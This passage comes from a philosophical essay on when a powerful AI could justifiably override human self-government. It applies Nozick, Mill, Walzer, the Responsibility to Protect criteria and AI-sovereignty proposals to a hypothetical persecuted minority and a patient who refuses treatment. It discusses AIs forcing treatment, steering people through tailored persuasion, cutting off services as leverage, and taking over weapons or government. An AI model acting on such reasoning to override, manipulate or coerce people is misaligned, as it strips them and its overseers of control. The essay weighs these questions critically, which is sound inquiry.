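Nozick replied that Sen was wrong to treat a right as a power to determine how society ranks two outcomes. He thought that people exercise their rights first, which fixes some facts about the world, and that society can then rank only the outcomes that remain. If Nozick has the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, society doesn't rank the outcomes in which he lives in New York. In the example, Prude declines to read the book, which removes the outcome where Prude reads it. Lewd decides to read it, which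 removes the outcome where nobody does. Only the outcome where Lewd reads it remains, so society has nothing to rank and no cycle can arise.

This avoids the contradiction, but Lewd reads the book although both men would have preferred Prude to read it. Nozick's defender can say that they are free to make a deal in which Lewd gives up the book on condition that Prude reads it. They would be exercising their rights by making that deal. If the AI forces the book on Prude because it predicts that they would have agreed, it relies on hypothetical consent and overrides him. The deal may also fail, since Prude has a reason to skip most of the pages and Lewd would find it hard to check.

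Later work suggests the conflict is hard to escape. Zamora Bonilla, a philosopher of science, reports a 2019 proof by Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle under more sophisticated assumptions. List (2004) finds in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that defining freedom as the absence of domination is vulnerable to a version of the same paradox. Anyone who wants a reserved domain to bind an AI therefore has to say whether it still binds when everyone inside it would prefer a different result.

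### Fixed rules in place of case-by-case help

One possible answer is to let people's shared preferences decide the rules and let outcomes depend on what people do under them. Yudkowsky arrived at a similar arrangement in *Free to Optimize* (2009), five years after his proposal about extrapolated wishes. He asks there how a very powerful AI could help people without taking over their lives.

His model is the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He once thought this foolish, because later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, that people can plan only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, the law exists to give people a stable setting in which to improve their own lives, rather than to produce the best result in every case.

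Yudkowsky then describes an AI that predicts you will earn $999,750 and wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It hands you $250 and leaves. It would have given you the full million if it had predicted you would do nothing, even though you seem to have earned 99.975% of the money yourself. He compares it with an AI that gives you a million dollars whatever you do.

| The AI's policy | You work | You do nothing | Difference made by working |
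|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Give you $1,000,000 regardless | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The more generous AI controls you less, because your work still determines how rich you become. Yudkowsky admits that this is an odd thing to care about, since the same gift of $250 can be harmless or stifling depending on how the AI decided to give it. He thinks people are entitled to care anyway, and that the AI should respect their wish not to have someone else steer their lives too closely. Pretending that no help will come doesn't solve the problem, because people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

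This reason for a binding domain doesn't depend on rights. If the AI reversed every vote whose result it disliked, voting in the region would be like working under the top-up policy, where the effort is real but the result would be the same without it. If the AI stepped in only to prevent massacres, nearly all votes would still take effect, so the argument is much stronger against frequent correction than against rare rescues.

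Yudkowsky suggests improving the rules of the world, keeping them stable and simple enough for people to understand, and otherwise leaving people alone. He observes that people build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by praying for it to make an exception. He offers this approach as a minimum standard for any better form of help. In the region, the AI might announce years in advance that no gun will fire at an unarmed person, whoever holds it. The assembly could then make its laws without guessing what the AI thinks of each one. In the patient's case, the AI might wipe out the illness before anyone catches it, so there would be no refusal for it to override.

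But the AI would have to interpret such rules, for example by judging whether someone is armed, whereas gravity works without any judgement. A reader commenting on the essay similarly objected that rules about what people care about may be complicated enough to require intelligence. A rule about guns would not stop a militia from burning houses, and a rule that covered arson would need exceptions for farmers clearing fields. Every exception requires a judgement about particular cases, which is what the fixed rules were meant to avoid. Whoever writes the rules also makes some political decisions for the region, although people can at least find out what they are.

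### Freedom that people have won themselves

People might not stay free for long under even good rules if someone else had to supply those rules. John Stuart Mill made this argument about nations in his 1859 essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*. He concluded that, as a general rule, a free country may not send help to people elsewhere who are struggling against their own rulers.

He thinks the only real test of whether a people is ready for free government is whether enough of them will risk hardship and danger to get it. If they won't, the freedom that foreigners give them will have "nothing real, nothing permanent", and the new government or some military leader will soon abolish the free institutions or keep them for show. A long struggle, he argues, teaches people to value what they are fighting for and to put their country's interest before their own, and they miss these lessons if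 outsiders win the struggle for them.

Mill makes an exception for self-defence, and thinks neighbouring countries may demand an end to a long civil war that neither side can win by decent means. His argument also doesn't apply when a foreign power is holding a people down, because their defeat then doesn't show how much they value freedom. He thinks intervention "to enforce non-intervention" is always rightful, though it may not be prudent. When Russia helped Austria crush the Hungarian uprising, he thought Britain would have been right to threaten to help the Hungarians.

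Mill's general rule is too strong as a prediction. West Germany and Japan became democracies under Allied occupation after 1945 and stayed democratic. His argument also assumes that the foreigners eventually leave. An AI could protect the new institutions indefinitely, so they might last, but the people would depend on the AI and might never learn to defend the institutions themselves. This version of Mill's worry matters most if the AI might fail, leave or change its aims.

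The region fits Mill's exceptions better than his rule against intervention. The minority is losing because it is small, as the Hungarians lost because Russia was large, and not because its members care too little about freedom. Michael Walzer, a political theorist who took up Mill's argument, also allowed intervention against massacre. Mill's essay better supports leaving the majority alone in its ordinary quarrels, where people on each side can still win by persuading others or organising.

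Mill applied his rule against intervention only among nations he considered civilised. He excluded peoples he called "barbarians", who he thought had no rights as nations except to treatment that would prepare them to become nations. A powerful AI might draw the same distinction between itself and humanity, and say it was governing people to prepare them for freedom. A rule against intervention that binds such an AI must protect people even when the stronger party thinks they are not yet fit to govern themselves.

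### Two refusals from 2026

Despain Zhou, writing in November 2026, rejects even a benevolent AI's claim to decide for everyone. He denies that anyone has the single set of reflective wishes that Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to calculate. He argues that a person, a society and an AI are each a coalition of wills competing for control. No settlement can satisfy all of them, so a permanent peace creates permanent losers, who are right to reject their loss of power. He concludes that no single force can be trusted with authority over everyone, and that people owe no allegiance to one that tries to exercise it.

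Despain Zhou adds, "I do not consent." Anyone who argues that he would hypothetically consent has to explain why this refusal doesn't count. He also hopes that if machines gain control, they might remember what people wrote and give control back. That hope depends on the machines being benevolent enough to respect a refusal, which is roughly what defenders of a reserved domain ask for.

His argument is strongest against permanent rule. It less clearly rules out an AI stopping one massacre and then withdrawing. Members of the region's minority are permanent losers too, and by his reasoning they are right to reject the majority's authority. If they ask the AI for help, respect for their will is a reason to help them.

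In *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), the engineer Josef Habdank tries to turn this kind of respect into instructions for an AI. Habdank proposes training an AI to consider that the universe may be a simulation whose operator uses free human lives as training data. If the AI coerced people, the data would reflect the AI's choices rather than theirs and lose its value. The operator might then end the simulation, and the AI with it. Habdank does not claim this is true, and would tell the AI that it is an open hypothesis.

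Much of the proposal's ethics can be separated from its cosmology. The AI "serves human choice, never substitutes its own choice for it". Nor does it help anyone impose a choice on somebody else. Habdank applies this to three kinds of case:

- If a competent person refuses help after learning the facts, the AI doesn't override the refusal, even if the help would save the person's life.
- If someone is unconscious, in shock or too young to decide, the AI helps in an emergency, because people can refuse help later but cannot make any choices after death.
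- If one person asks the AI to coerce or harm another, it declines. It may also protect the other person, because the respect it owes to people's choices doesn't extend to choices to coerce others.

The AI acts on harms it can see. It may not intervene for a speculative, distant benefit or refuse ordinary help because of a speculative, distant harm. In the region, this rule would forbid a takeover when the hostile speech begins but allow the AI to protect people once the militias form.

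Habdank reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows whether such training would make an AI more respectful. He proposes a useful comparison between a model that learns the whole worldview and one that learns the same commitments as plain rules. He would prefer the plain rules if they worked as well. Using them would also remove an awkward feature of his proposal, which protects the patient's refusal partly because overriding it might endanger the AI.

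### People who chose nothing

A five-year-old in the minority did not vote for the assembly, cannot argue with it and cannot leave the region without an adult. If the AI lets the militia in out of respect for self-government, that decision is hard to justify to the child's parents.

Nozick and Habdank can both reply that their principles allow the AI to defend the child, just as a bystander may trip a gunman. This is a good reply, but it changes the position from never overriding people to never overriding choices that are within their rights. The dispute about thresholds then becomes a dispute about where those rights end. Killing is easy to exclude, but compulsory registration is harder because states also compel people to pay taxes, attend school and register their cars. If the AI protects people from every coercive law, the region can make almost no political decisions, but if it protects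 them only from violence, the minority may lose its homes before the AI acts.

A strictly pacifist AI would refuse to use force even against the militia. With great resources, it could still open a road out, bring in food, put up walls or drive armoured buses between the gunmen and the village. Such help would save many people, so an AI's power can make force less necessary as well as easier to use. But a militia might surround the village before the buses arrive, and the pacifist AI would then let the killing happen.

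A pacifist can argue that an AI allowed to use force in good causes will sometimes be wrong about which causes are good, and that over many years its mistakes will kill more people than its rescues save. This may be true, but it is an argument from consequences, so better evidence about the AI's mistakes could overturn it. A pacifist who wants the rule against force to hold whatever the evidence shows has to accept the deaths of some people who never agreed to that rule.

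Children raise a further problem, even in nonviolent families and communities. Suppose parents refuse a transfusion for their young daughter. Habdank's rule for emergencies clearly favors the transfusion, since she can reject or embrace their religion later only if she lives. The rule is less helpful if the parents merely keep her out of school. The AI could let her miss her education or take her from her family for ten years, and it couldn't undo either when she turned eighteen. Either way somebody makes a lasting choice on her behalf, so respect for choice doesn't tell the AI what to do. The AI would have to decide what children need, and people disagree about that too.

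### Advice and persuasion

Opponents of force often answer that the AI can still voice its objections. Mill held that society may use compulsion only to prevent harm to others, but he allowed other ways of showing disapproval. In *On Liberty*, he lists "advice, instruction, persuasion, and avoidance" as the permissible responses to conduct that affects only the person concerned. In his essay on nations, he similarly allows a free country to give foreign rebels the moral support of its opinion.

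Mill was thinking of people trying to persuade other people. A listener can usually spot a weak argument, ask someone else or leave. An AI might know in advance which argument will work on a particular person, and could keep repeating it in different forms for months. It could do this without lying. There are many honest ways to explain an illness to a patient, using different examples and putting different facts first. If the AI can foresee which explanations will lead the patient to accept treatment and which to refuse it, it partly makes the decision when it picks one.

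Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, used computer simulations to examine this sort of influence. They argue that an AI tasked with satisfying people's intentions can succeed by changing those intentions, because people form their goals partly in response to their surroundings. Their simulated AI makes recommendations and revises its estimate of an action's value after each outcome. It is truthful and doesn't coerce anyone, but small biases that arise by chance can still grow as the interaction continues. In simulations where the AI could affect values, it changed them drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

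The simulations show how slight but steady pressure could add up. They involved no human subjects, so they don't measure how much an AI could influence a real patient or voter. The size of the drift also depends on how the model represents values. Mitelut and colleagues suggest building in a fixed limit on an AI's influence over people's values. Such a limit would prevent a slow takeover by persuasion, but it would also stop the AI from arguing as effectively as it could for peace if the region's majority were turning violent.

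Mitelut and colleagues also suggest that an AI may pre-empt people's agency once it can predict their choices well enough, for example with more than 30% accuracy. Prediction alone seems the wrong test. A woman may know exactly what her husband will order in a restaurant without influencing his choice. She does influence it if she predicts how he would respond to different lists of dishes and has the waiter mention the list that will make him order the fish.

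How much persuasion amounts to control also depends on who is deciding. Suppose that 52% of the region's voters support registration, and that conversations with the AI change the minds of 3% of the electorate, all of them supporters. Support falls to 49% and the measure fails. The AI has determined the result, even though 97% of voters vote as they would have anyway and the other 3% may have heard only good arguments. A 3% chance of changing the patient's mind, by contrast, would be ordinary advice. An effect too small to threaten anyone's freedom can therefore settle a close election, and an AI that can repeat it in every election has something close to a veto.

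Yudkowsky's distinction between topping people up and giving them a fixed sum suggests a way to tell advice from an override. An adviser leaves the decision to you if they would give the same explanation whatever you were going to decide, but if they keep changing it until you agree, they have settled the result in advance. An AI advising a patient could explain the illness in words the patient understands, answer questions, give its recommendation, and then stop. It could adapt its explanation to improve understanding, but not to get agreement. It should be willing to reveal its method, since manipulation tends to fail once the listener knows about it.

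Some people will die because of this standard. A few patients who would have accepted treatment after twenty conversations will refuse it after three, and some of them would later have been grateful for more persuasion. The standard is also hard to apply, because better understanding often does change people's minds, and an AI that expects this has a motive to call all its persuasion education. It would help if patients could also consult a doctor, a priest and a different AI, so that no single adviser controls what they hear. In the region, the AI could publish its arguments where opponents can answer them, instead of holding millions of private conversations that nobody else can check.

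Even open and honest persuasion may have effects that can't be seen in any single conversation. Despain Zhou complains of hearing the language model Claude in conference talks, emails and videos, as many different people start to sound the same. That is one writer's impression, and people who use the same model for their slides may still disagree about politics. But if they also come to rely on it for their opinions, the region could keep its elections while losing much of the disagreement that made them worth holding.

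### Refusing to help

An AI that refuses to build the register of the minority uses no force. Habdank would require it to refuse, because building the register would lend the AI's power to some people against others. Refusing leaves people to act by themselves, which makes it look like the safest option in the dilemma, but after years of relying on the AI they may no longer be able to act without it.

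A refusal can be judged by comparing people's position afterwards with where they would have been if the AI had never existed. If the region still has clerks and filing cabinets, the assembly can pass its law and compile the register by hand, so the AI has withheld a benefit. If the AI has replaced all the clerks and holds the only records, its refusal leaves the assembly less able to govern than it was before the AI arrived.

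Nozick makes a similar comparison in his theory of property. He generally let owners withhold what belongs to them, but thought that nobody may acquire something unowned if this makes others worse off by depriving them of its use. For example, a person may not take or buy all the world's drinkable water and then decide who drinks. An AI that has taken over every power station, while the human engineers retired and nobody trained new ones, is in much the same position, so even a theory as friendly to owners as Nozick's gives it little freedom to switch off the power.

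What the AI refuses to do also matters. By declining to compile the register, it avoids taking part in one wrong. Cutting off the region's electricity until the assembly repeals the law uses people's dependence on the AI to dictate a political decision, and it harms the minority along with everyone else. Even without violence, this leaves the assembly with no more real choice than if the AI had suspended it. Refusing only to compile the register can have the same effect, for example when no other system can hold the data, but at least the AI has not sought that leverage.

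The AI could keep its refusals from becoming vetoes by making sure that people can manage without it, for example by keeping paper copies of the records, training human engineers and giving notice before withdrawing a service. The people of the region could then dismiss it, which is a large part of governing themselves, but they could also register the minority without its help. Somebody who rejects force has to accept this, because an AI that deliberately keeps people dependent so that it can block their worst decisions is also overriding them, though less openly. Registering the minority by hand would still take longer and need the cooperation of many more officials, some of whom might refuse, and the delay would give families time to leave.

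Refusing to help does very little good in the patient's case, because the patient can decline treatment without the AI. The AI has almost nothing to withhold except care that the patient wants for other reasons, such as pain relief. If the AI provided pain relief only after the patient agreed to the cure, and no one else could relieve the pain, the patient might well agree within a day, without the AI having used any force.

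## Thresholds for stopping a community that turns on its own members

Most people who want an AI to stay out of a region's politics would still want it to stop a massacre there. They can hold both views by setting a threshold in advance and allowing the AI to override the region's decisions only beyond it. A wasteful budget falls short of that threshold, so it would stand however much better the AI's own budget would be. Nozick and Habdank reach a similar position, because both would let the AI defend a child from a militia.

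It is hard to set a threshold that serves both the majority and the minority. The majority needs a short, public list of forbidden acts so that it can plan its laws, but the minority needs the AI to step in before the killing starts, which requires some freedom to act on warning signs. States have long faced the same problem in deciding when to intervene in neighbouring countries, and their answers are more detailed than anything yet written for AI.

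### Walzer's exceptions

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer turns Mill's argument about nations into a presumption against intervention. Foreigners should generally treat a state as the work of its own people, even when its government is a dictatorship, and leave those people to change it. Walzer allows three exceptions:

- Outsiders may help a community that is fighting to break away, once it has shown that it is a distinct people with real support.
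- They may enter a civil war to balance a foreign power that has already joined the other side, as Mill wanted Britain to do for Hungary.
- They may use force against a government that enslaves or massacres people within its borders, because these acts "shock the moral conscience of mankind".

Walzer allows rescue from massacre because a people being slaughtered by its own government is no longer a community governing itself, so the government can't invoke self-determination in its defence. In the formula, *A* falls to roughly zero, rather than being outweighed by a huge *H*. If self-government simply had a very large weight, twenty years of censorship and petty discrimination might eventually do enough harm to justify an invasion. For Walzer they never justify one, because a country that censors its newspapers is still running its own affairs, however badly.

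The region is a hard case for this reasoning, because its majority goes on governing itself during the killing, collecting taxes, mending roads and holding elections. A defender of Walzer has to say that the minority no longer belongs to the community that is governing itself. That seems right, but it was already largely true when the assembly took the minority's homes, which falls well short of Walzer's threshold for intervention.

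Walzer's best example of a rescue is India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, when the Pakistani army was killing Bengalis and millions had fled across the border. India also wanted to weaken Pakistan, but Walzer accepts mixed motives if the rescuer's aims match those of the victims. The Indian army won in two weeks, left within months and did not try to run the new state of Bangladesh. He is much more critical of the American invasion of Cuba in 1898. The Cuban rebels had wanted supplies and recognition, but the United States occupied the island instead.

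A high threshold makes sense for armies because wars kill people, and few evils short of massacre are worth a war. Governments also tend to invade for their own advantage and to misunderstand the places they invade. An AI that could disable every rifle in the region without hurting anyone would avoid the deaths of a war, and a value-aligned AI might also avoid the selfish motives and the misunderstanding. If these were the only reasons for a high threshold, the AI should step in much earlier than India did. Anyone who wants it to wait for a massacre must therefore appeal to the value of self-government or the danger of letting something so powerful act often.

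### The responsibility to protect

In 1994 the members of the United Nations failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the UN's permission. The Canadian government then set up a commission to work out when outsiders may intervene. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect the state's people, and that if a state can't or won't do so, other states take on some of that duty.

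The commission set six criteria for using military force:

- Just cause requires large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing, either under way or likely to happen soon.
- Right intention means that the main purpose is to stop or prevent suffering. Support from the victims and from neighbouring countries is evidence of this.
- Last resort means that outsiders have good reason to think milder measures would fail, though they need not have tried every one.
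- Proportional means are the smallest scale, length and intensity of force that will protect the people at risk.
- Reasonable prospects means that the intervention is likely to work and unlikely to do more harm than inaction.
- Right authority means, above all, approval from the UN Security Council.

The commission did not say how many deaths count as "large-scale", but it said outsiders could act on clear evidence of a coming massacre so that they would not have to wait for it to begin. It excluded systematic racial discrimination and political imprisonment as grounds for military force, although it thought other kinds of pressure might be appropriate. In the region, registration would therefore not be just cause for military force, and neither would confiscation unless it was part of a campaign to drive the minority out.

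The "reasonable prospects" criterion is easier for a powerful AI to meet, because the AI is likely to succeed. The "last resort" criterion is harder to meet, because an AI with thousands of armoured buses has alternatives that no foreign army ever had. If the AI can get everyone out safely, it hasn't reached its last resort, even when the militias are already marching. But under this strict reading, any militia could empty a village by threatening it, because the AI would evacuate the residents. The commission counted forced expulsion as ethnic cleansing, so an evacuation can save the residents' lives and still complete the ethnic cleansing.

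World leaders accepted a narrower version at the 2005 UN summit, agreeing that each state must protect its population from four crimes and prevent their incitement. Genocide means killing or other acts intended to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, such as attacks on civilians. Ethnic cleansing means forcing a group out of an area by violence or terror. Crimes against humanity are widespread or systematic attacks on civilians, including murder, enslavement, deportation and persecution.

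The leaders left out the commission's criteria for force. They said they were prepared to act through the Security Council, case by case, where peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect people. They also dropped natural disasters, which the commission had included where a government let its people die. But the 2005 version might apply sooner than the commission's in some cases, because persecution can count as a crime against humanity before there are many deaths. A lawyer could therefore argue that the region qualifies when the assembly confiscates the minority's homes.

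The test of manifest failure is useful for an AI because it is based on how the authorities behave. Every region has murders. If the police arrest the murderers and the courts convict them, the region is handling the matter itself, even in a year with many murders. If militiamen kill a family and the mayor attends the militia's parade the next day, the AI should worry even if far fewer people have died. When killing is very fast, the failure can become manifest too late, and officials can stage a few trials to hide it. But the test makes it clear that a region that wants to be left alone can achieve this by protecting everyone who lives there.

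### An AI that holds the weapons

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would give AI systems a permanent role in stopping the worst human decisions. Under the plan, the United States and China monitor each other's computer chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Teslo, a critic of handover, calls the plan the most concrete account of the idea.

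In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes people handing what he calls the sovereignty layer of government to AIs once they are very certain the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. Humans keep the policy layer, so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. If somebody stages a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Alexander argues that the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war and broken treaties, come from people doing bad things, so aligned AIs should have the final say over the means of doing them.

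The two layers may be more Alexander's idea than part of the plan. He wrote a small part of the plan but is not a co-author, and he presents the post as his own opinion. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, describes it as a recommendation and does not discuss the layers.

Alexander's examples define the AI's authority by what the AI controls. One advantage is that the AI can stop a launch by leaving the missiles where they are, without sending anyone into a country. It still needs judgement, since a launch "for no reason" differs from a launch in reply to an attack, and the president may be certain that an attack has begun. But it only has to judge the use of a few weapons, not everything a government does.

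For the same reason, this arrangement may do nothing for the region. There is no coup, and the assembly passes its measures lawfully, so registration and confiscation look like policy. The AI could keep the army's tanks away from the militias, but militias can kill a great many people with rifles and machetes. A broader reading would put all organised violence in the sovereignty layer, because controlling force is a central function of the state. The AI would then act as soon as militias formed. Alexander's two examples don't settle which reading is right, and thousands of lives in the region could depend on the choice.

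Whether AIs would stop the persecution also depends on what they are aligned to. Alexander expects people to spend the 2030s deciding how far AIs should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. He thinks each country will probably give its AIs its own values, or let companies and individuals do so, and that the AIs will then bargain over conflicts. If the region's national government approves of the persecution, an AI aligned to that government might guard the missiles perfectly but do nothing to protect the minority from the militias.

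### The night watchman

Alexander's October essay on handover also includes "Kemalist AI" and "Night Watchman". An illustration in Parekh's newsletter places the essay's five versions of AI rule on a slider that starts with human control. Kemalist AI is closest to human control, the Night Watchman is fourth and the godlike AI is last. Kemalism is the programme of Kemal Atatürk, who founded the Turkish republic. The Turkish army later removed several elected governments in the name of Kemalism. A Kemalist AI may therefore be one that guards a constitution and otherwise leaves politics alone, but this is a guess from the name.

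The Night Watchman has a small job, but it is perhaps placed beside the godlike AI because an AI must be stronger than every army to keep the peace among them. Limiting what it does leaves nearly all of that strength in place.

A separate proposal with the same name gives much more detail. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* is about a scenario in which countries race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) after researchers have mostly solved alignment. Its author, an alignment researcher, suggests that the leading powers jointly build an ASI whose main job is to keep the peace. The name comes from Nozick's night-watchman state, which does little more than protect people from violence and theft.

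The watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave one-off murders to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the attack was bound to fail. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It could warn the region's militias while they were still gathering, and most of them might go home. A credible warning is a mild response, and it would probably be enough in most cases.

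The line between genocide and murder is hard to apply early on, because mass killing often begins with a few deaths, each of which may look like a crime for the local police. If militiamen kill one family on Monday and two more on Thursday, an AI that classified each attack separately could leave all of them to the authorities who tolerate the militias. Adding the UN's test of manifest failure would help, because the AI could stop treating murders as local matters once officials had stopped investigating them.

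A watchman could also make the minority's position worse. One reader of the proposal commented that negotiations between countries rest on war as a last resort, so a world that bans war needs something to replace it. Rebellion plays a similar role inside a country. Suppose that after the confiscation, 500 members of the minority take up arms to recover their homes. Nozick's watchman would dismantle militias that threatened its monopoly on force, and an AI that followed that model too literally would disarm the rebels and leave the majority in the stolen houses. If an AI takes away people's means of resisting lesser wrongs, it has a reason to intervene against some of those wrongs itself, which would lower its threshold.

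The powers that built the watchman would also write the exceptions to its rules. The author thinks China might demand a special rule for Taiwan, and that accepting one would be sad but perhaps necessary. The author is encouraged by the American founders, who settled disputes such as the one over the slave trade because they all wanted a union. But enslaved people had no part in that settlement, which protected the trade for another twenty years. If the region lies inside a major power, its minority might likewise find that the watchman's founders had bargained away its protection long before the assembly met.

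The author would also have the watchman go beyond keeping the peace and stop rival superintelligences, early claims to distant parts of space, permanent dictatorships enforced by AI, and extortion in negotiations between countries. Each addition has a sensible purpose, but to police extortion, an AI has to decide which of the threats politicians constantly make to each other are unfair.

For unclear cases, the paper suggests a panel of people, with or without help from AI, or a superintelligence that simulates such a panel. Another option is for the AI to work out a fair bargain between the world's powers in proportion to their strength, which would disadvantage a small minority. The paper also considers dividing the watchman into separate systems, so that one proposes an action, another checks that it is within the watchman's remit and a third carries it out. In the region, this would mean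 that the system that proposed disarming the militias could not also declare that they were moving towards genocide.

### The region under each version

The table shows when each of these versions would allow an override by force in the region. The three written for states are applied as if the AI were the intervening army.

| Stage | Walzer | Commission, 2001 | UN summit, 2005 | Two layers | Night watchman |
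|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile speech | No | No | No | No | No |
| Registration | No | No | No | No | No |
| Confiscation | No | Only if it is driving the minority out | Perhaps, as persecution | No | Probably not |
| Militias form | Perhaps, if massacre is very near | Yes, on clear evidence of coming mass killing | Perhaps, if the Security Council agrees | Only on the broad reading | Warning, then force |
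| Killing | Yes, once it is a massacre | Yes | Yes, if the Council agrees | Only on the broad reading | Yes, once it goes beyond isolated murders |

None of these thresholds would allow force against the hostile speech or the registration. This is reasonable, because an AI that overrode every ugly campaign would soon be running elections. The AI could still answer the broadcasters and refuse to compile the register, because the thresholds restrict only force.

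Confiscation is more troubling. If the assembly takes the minority's property and then stops, the minority is left poor and registered but alive, and under several of these thresholds the AI could not reverse the confiscation. A public threshold can even encourage confiscation, because the assembly then knows how far it can go. It also deters massacres, since an assembly that knows the AI will stop a massacre has less reason to start one. An earlier threshold could keep that deterrent and also cover confiscation, but it would have to distinguish this law from land reforms, taxes and compulsory purchases, which also take property from people who object.

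### What the trigger should be

Most of these lines combine several tests. It is easier to see what each test does by taking them separately.

| Trigger | First met in the region | What it lets pass | What else it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of act, such as massacre or enslavement | When the killing starts | Registration and confiscation | Very little |
| Number of victims | Some way into the killing | The destruction of a small group | A badly run health service |
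| Irreversible harm | At the first death | Property that someone could still return | A dam that floods a valley |
| Loss of the power to leave or protest | When the region closes its borders, courts or newspapers to the minority | A sudden massacre of people with full rights | Strict quarantine in an epidemic |
| Request by the victims | As soon as they ask, perhaps at registration | The killing of people too frightened to ask | A minority's appeal against an ordinary tax |

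A list of forbidden acts is the trigger for intervention that people can most easily understand and plan for, but persecutors can avoid the listed acts and do harm in other ways. An assembly that knows the AI will stop shootings may instead cut off a district's food, or move its people to a desert and call it resettlement. The AI would have to judge acts by what they do to people, whatever the assembly calls them.

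Numerical thresholds give odd results, though they seem more objective. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, a militia could kill every member of a minority of 600 without the AI intervening. With a threshold of 10% of the group, the AI would intervene after 60 of those deaths, but a militia could kill nearly a million members of a group of ten million. The AI could act at whichever threshold was reached first. But if it counted only people already killed, it would always act too late to save them, so it would have to count the deaths it expected and rely on its forecasts being accurate.

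If a later assembly could return the confiscated houses, the AI may have a good reason to wait and let the region correct its own mistake. But returning them gets harder as the houses decay, families scatter and new owners have children there. It also requires somebody with the power to demand it. If the minority makes up 5% of the voters and the rest are content, the confiscation may never be reversed, even if the law allows it.

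The case for leaving a region's politics alone assumes that people who lose a vote can argue, organise and try again, or move away if that fails. That assumption is false once the majority shuts the minority out of the courts and newspapers and stops it from leaving. Using this point as the threshold for intervention suggests a limited override. The AI could keep the roads and newspapers open and leave the assembly's other decisions alone. A family might still lose its home under this rule, but it could make the loss public and leave the region alive.

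The trigger would not protect people who kept every legal right until a militia attacked them, so it needs an exception for violence. It also doesn't specify how much power is enough. A minority of 5% may have its votes, newspapers and lawyers and still lose every time. If that triggered an override, the AI would be protecting small groups from ordinary majority rule.

If the victims ask for help, the AI isn't imposing its own idea of rescue. The Cuban rebels, for example, knew they wanted help without an occupation. But it is hard for victims to ask when asking is dangerous, and members of the minority may disagree. Suppose 60% want the AI to stay away because they fear that a rescue will mark them as traitors, while 40% beg it to come. The AI can send buses for those who want to leave without forcing the others aboard, but disarming the militia affects both groups. On disarmament, the 40%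 have the stronger claim, because a person can refuse protection for themselves but not for a neighbour who is about to die.

The AI could set a separate threshold for each response. It could offer transport to anyone who asked, keep the borders open once the region tried to close them, and disarm militias only when mass killing was likely and officials were doing nothing about it. The threshold for taking over the government would be much higher. With this scheme, a false alarm at an early stage does little harm, because the region loses nothing if the AI offers buses and nobody wants one.

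### Stopping the killing or governing the region

Passing the threshold makes some override permissible but doesn't determine how large it should be. The commission called for the least force that would protect people, and the night watchman's destruction of weapons fits that standard well. The AI could disable the militias' guns and trucks and leave the assembly in session.

That might work for a week, but the militias could return with knives, and the AI can't remove every kitchen knife in the region. It could station machines around the minority's villages, which would protect people at home but not on the way to work. Protecting them more completely would require the AI to watch more of the region's life.

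Removing the leaders would go further, and in some countries it would be enough. If a small clique had seized power and ordered the killing, its removal could restore self-government. But in the region, most voters approved at every stage, so they would probably elect similar leaders. If the AI removed those too, it would be choosing the government by elimination. Foreign powers have widened their aims in this way. In Libya in 2011, an intervention to protect civilians ended with the fall of the government.

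The last option is to suspend the assembly and govern the region, as India's central government can do to a state under President's Rule. The AI could then return the houses, rebuild the courts and prosecute the killers. This work is worthwhile, and without it the killing may resume once the AI stops watching. In later essays, Walzer came to doubt that rescuers should always leave quickly, since some places need protection for years. But the original threshold was for stopping a massacre, so once the killing has ended, the AI needs a separate reason for each further month of rule. The risk of renewed killing is not enough, because it will last for a generation and would justify ruling the region for that long.

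A fair test of proportion is whether each measure protects someone from the harm that crossed the threshold. Guarding the villages and prosecuting murderers would pass. Returning the houses probably would too, because people without homes are easy to drive out. Rewriting the school curriculum to reduce hatred might save more lives in the long run than any of these measures, but it would give the AI control over what the next generation of voters believes.

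The AI might avoid most of this by letting the minority govern itself. It would protect a border between the two communities and leave each to its own assembly. Neither could then persecute the other, and the AI would not have to run schools or courts. This would work best if the minority already lived together in one area. If its members were spread across many towns, the AI would have to move thousands of families to create the border, and some would refuse to go.

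## Thresholds for stopping a person from harming themselves

The thresholds for stopping a massacre give strange results when an AI applies them to a patient who refuses a cure. If the threshold is irreversible harm, the AI is allowed to force treatment on anyone who turns down a life-saving operation. If it is a large number of victims, the AI is never allowed to force treatment, even on a delirious patient who thinks the surgeon is a burglar. Neither threshold depends on how the victims came to be at risk. That is reasonable for a massacre, because the victims never agreed to the risk. The patient has accepted it, so the AI has to determine whether that acceptance is genuine.

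### Mill's principle and its exceptions

Under Mill's harm principle, society may use compulsion only to prevent harm to others. He wrote in *On Liberty*, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign."

Mill knew that people who harm themselves often hurt their families too. He thought society could intervene when someone broke a definite duty to another person, but only because of that duty. If a man spends so much that he can't feed his children, society may punish him for neglecting them, but not for his extravagance. A patient with young children may likewise have to provide for them, but it is much less clear that they must accept surgery, since nobody forbids parents to become soldiers or deep-sea divers.

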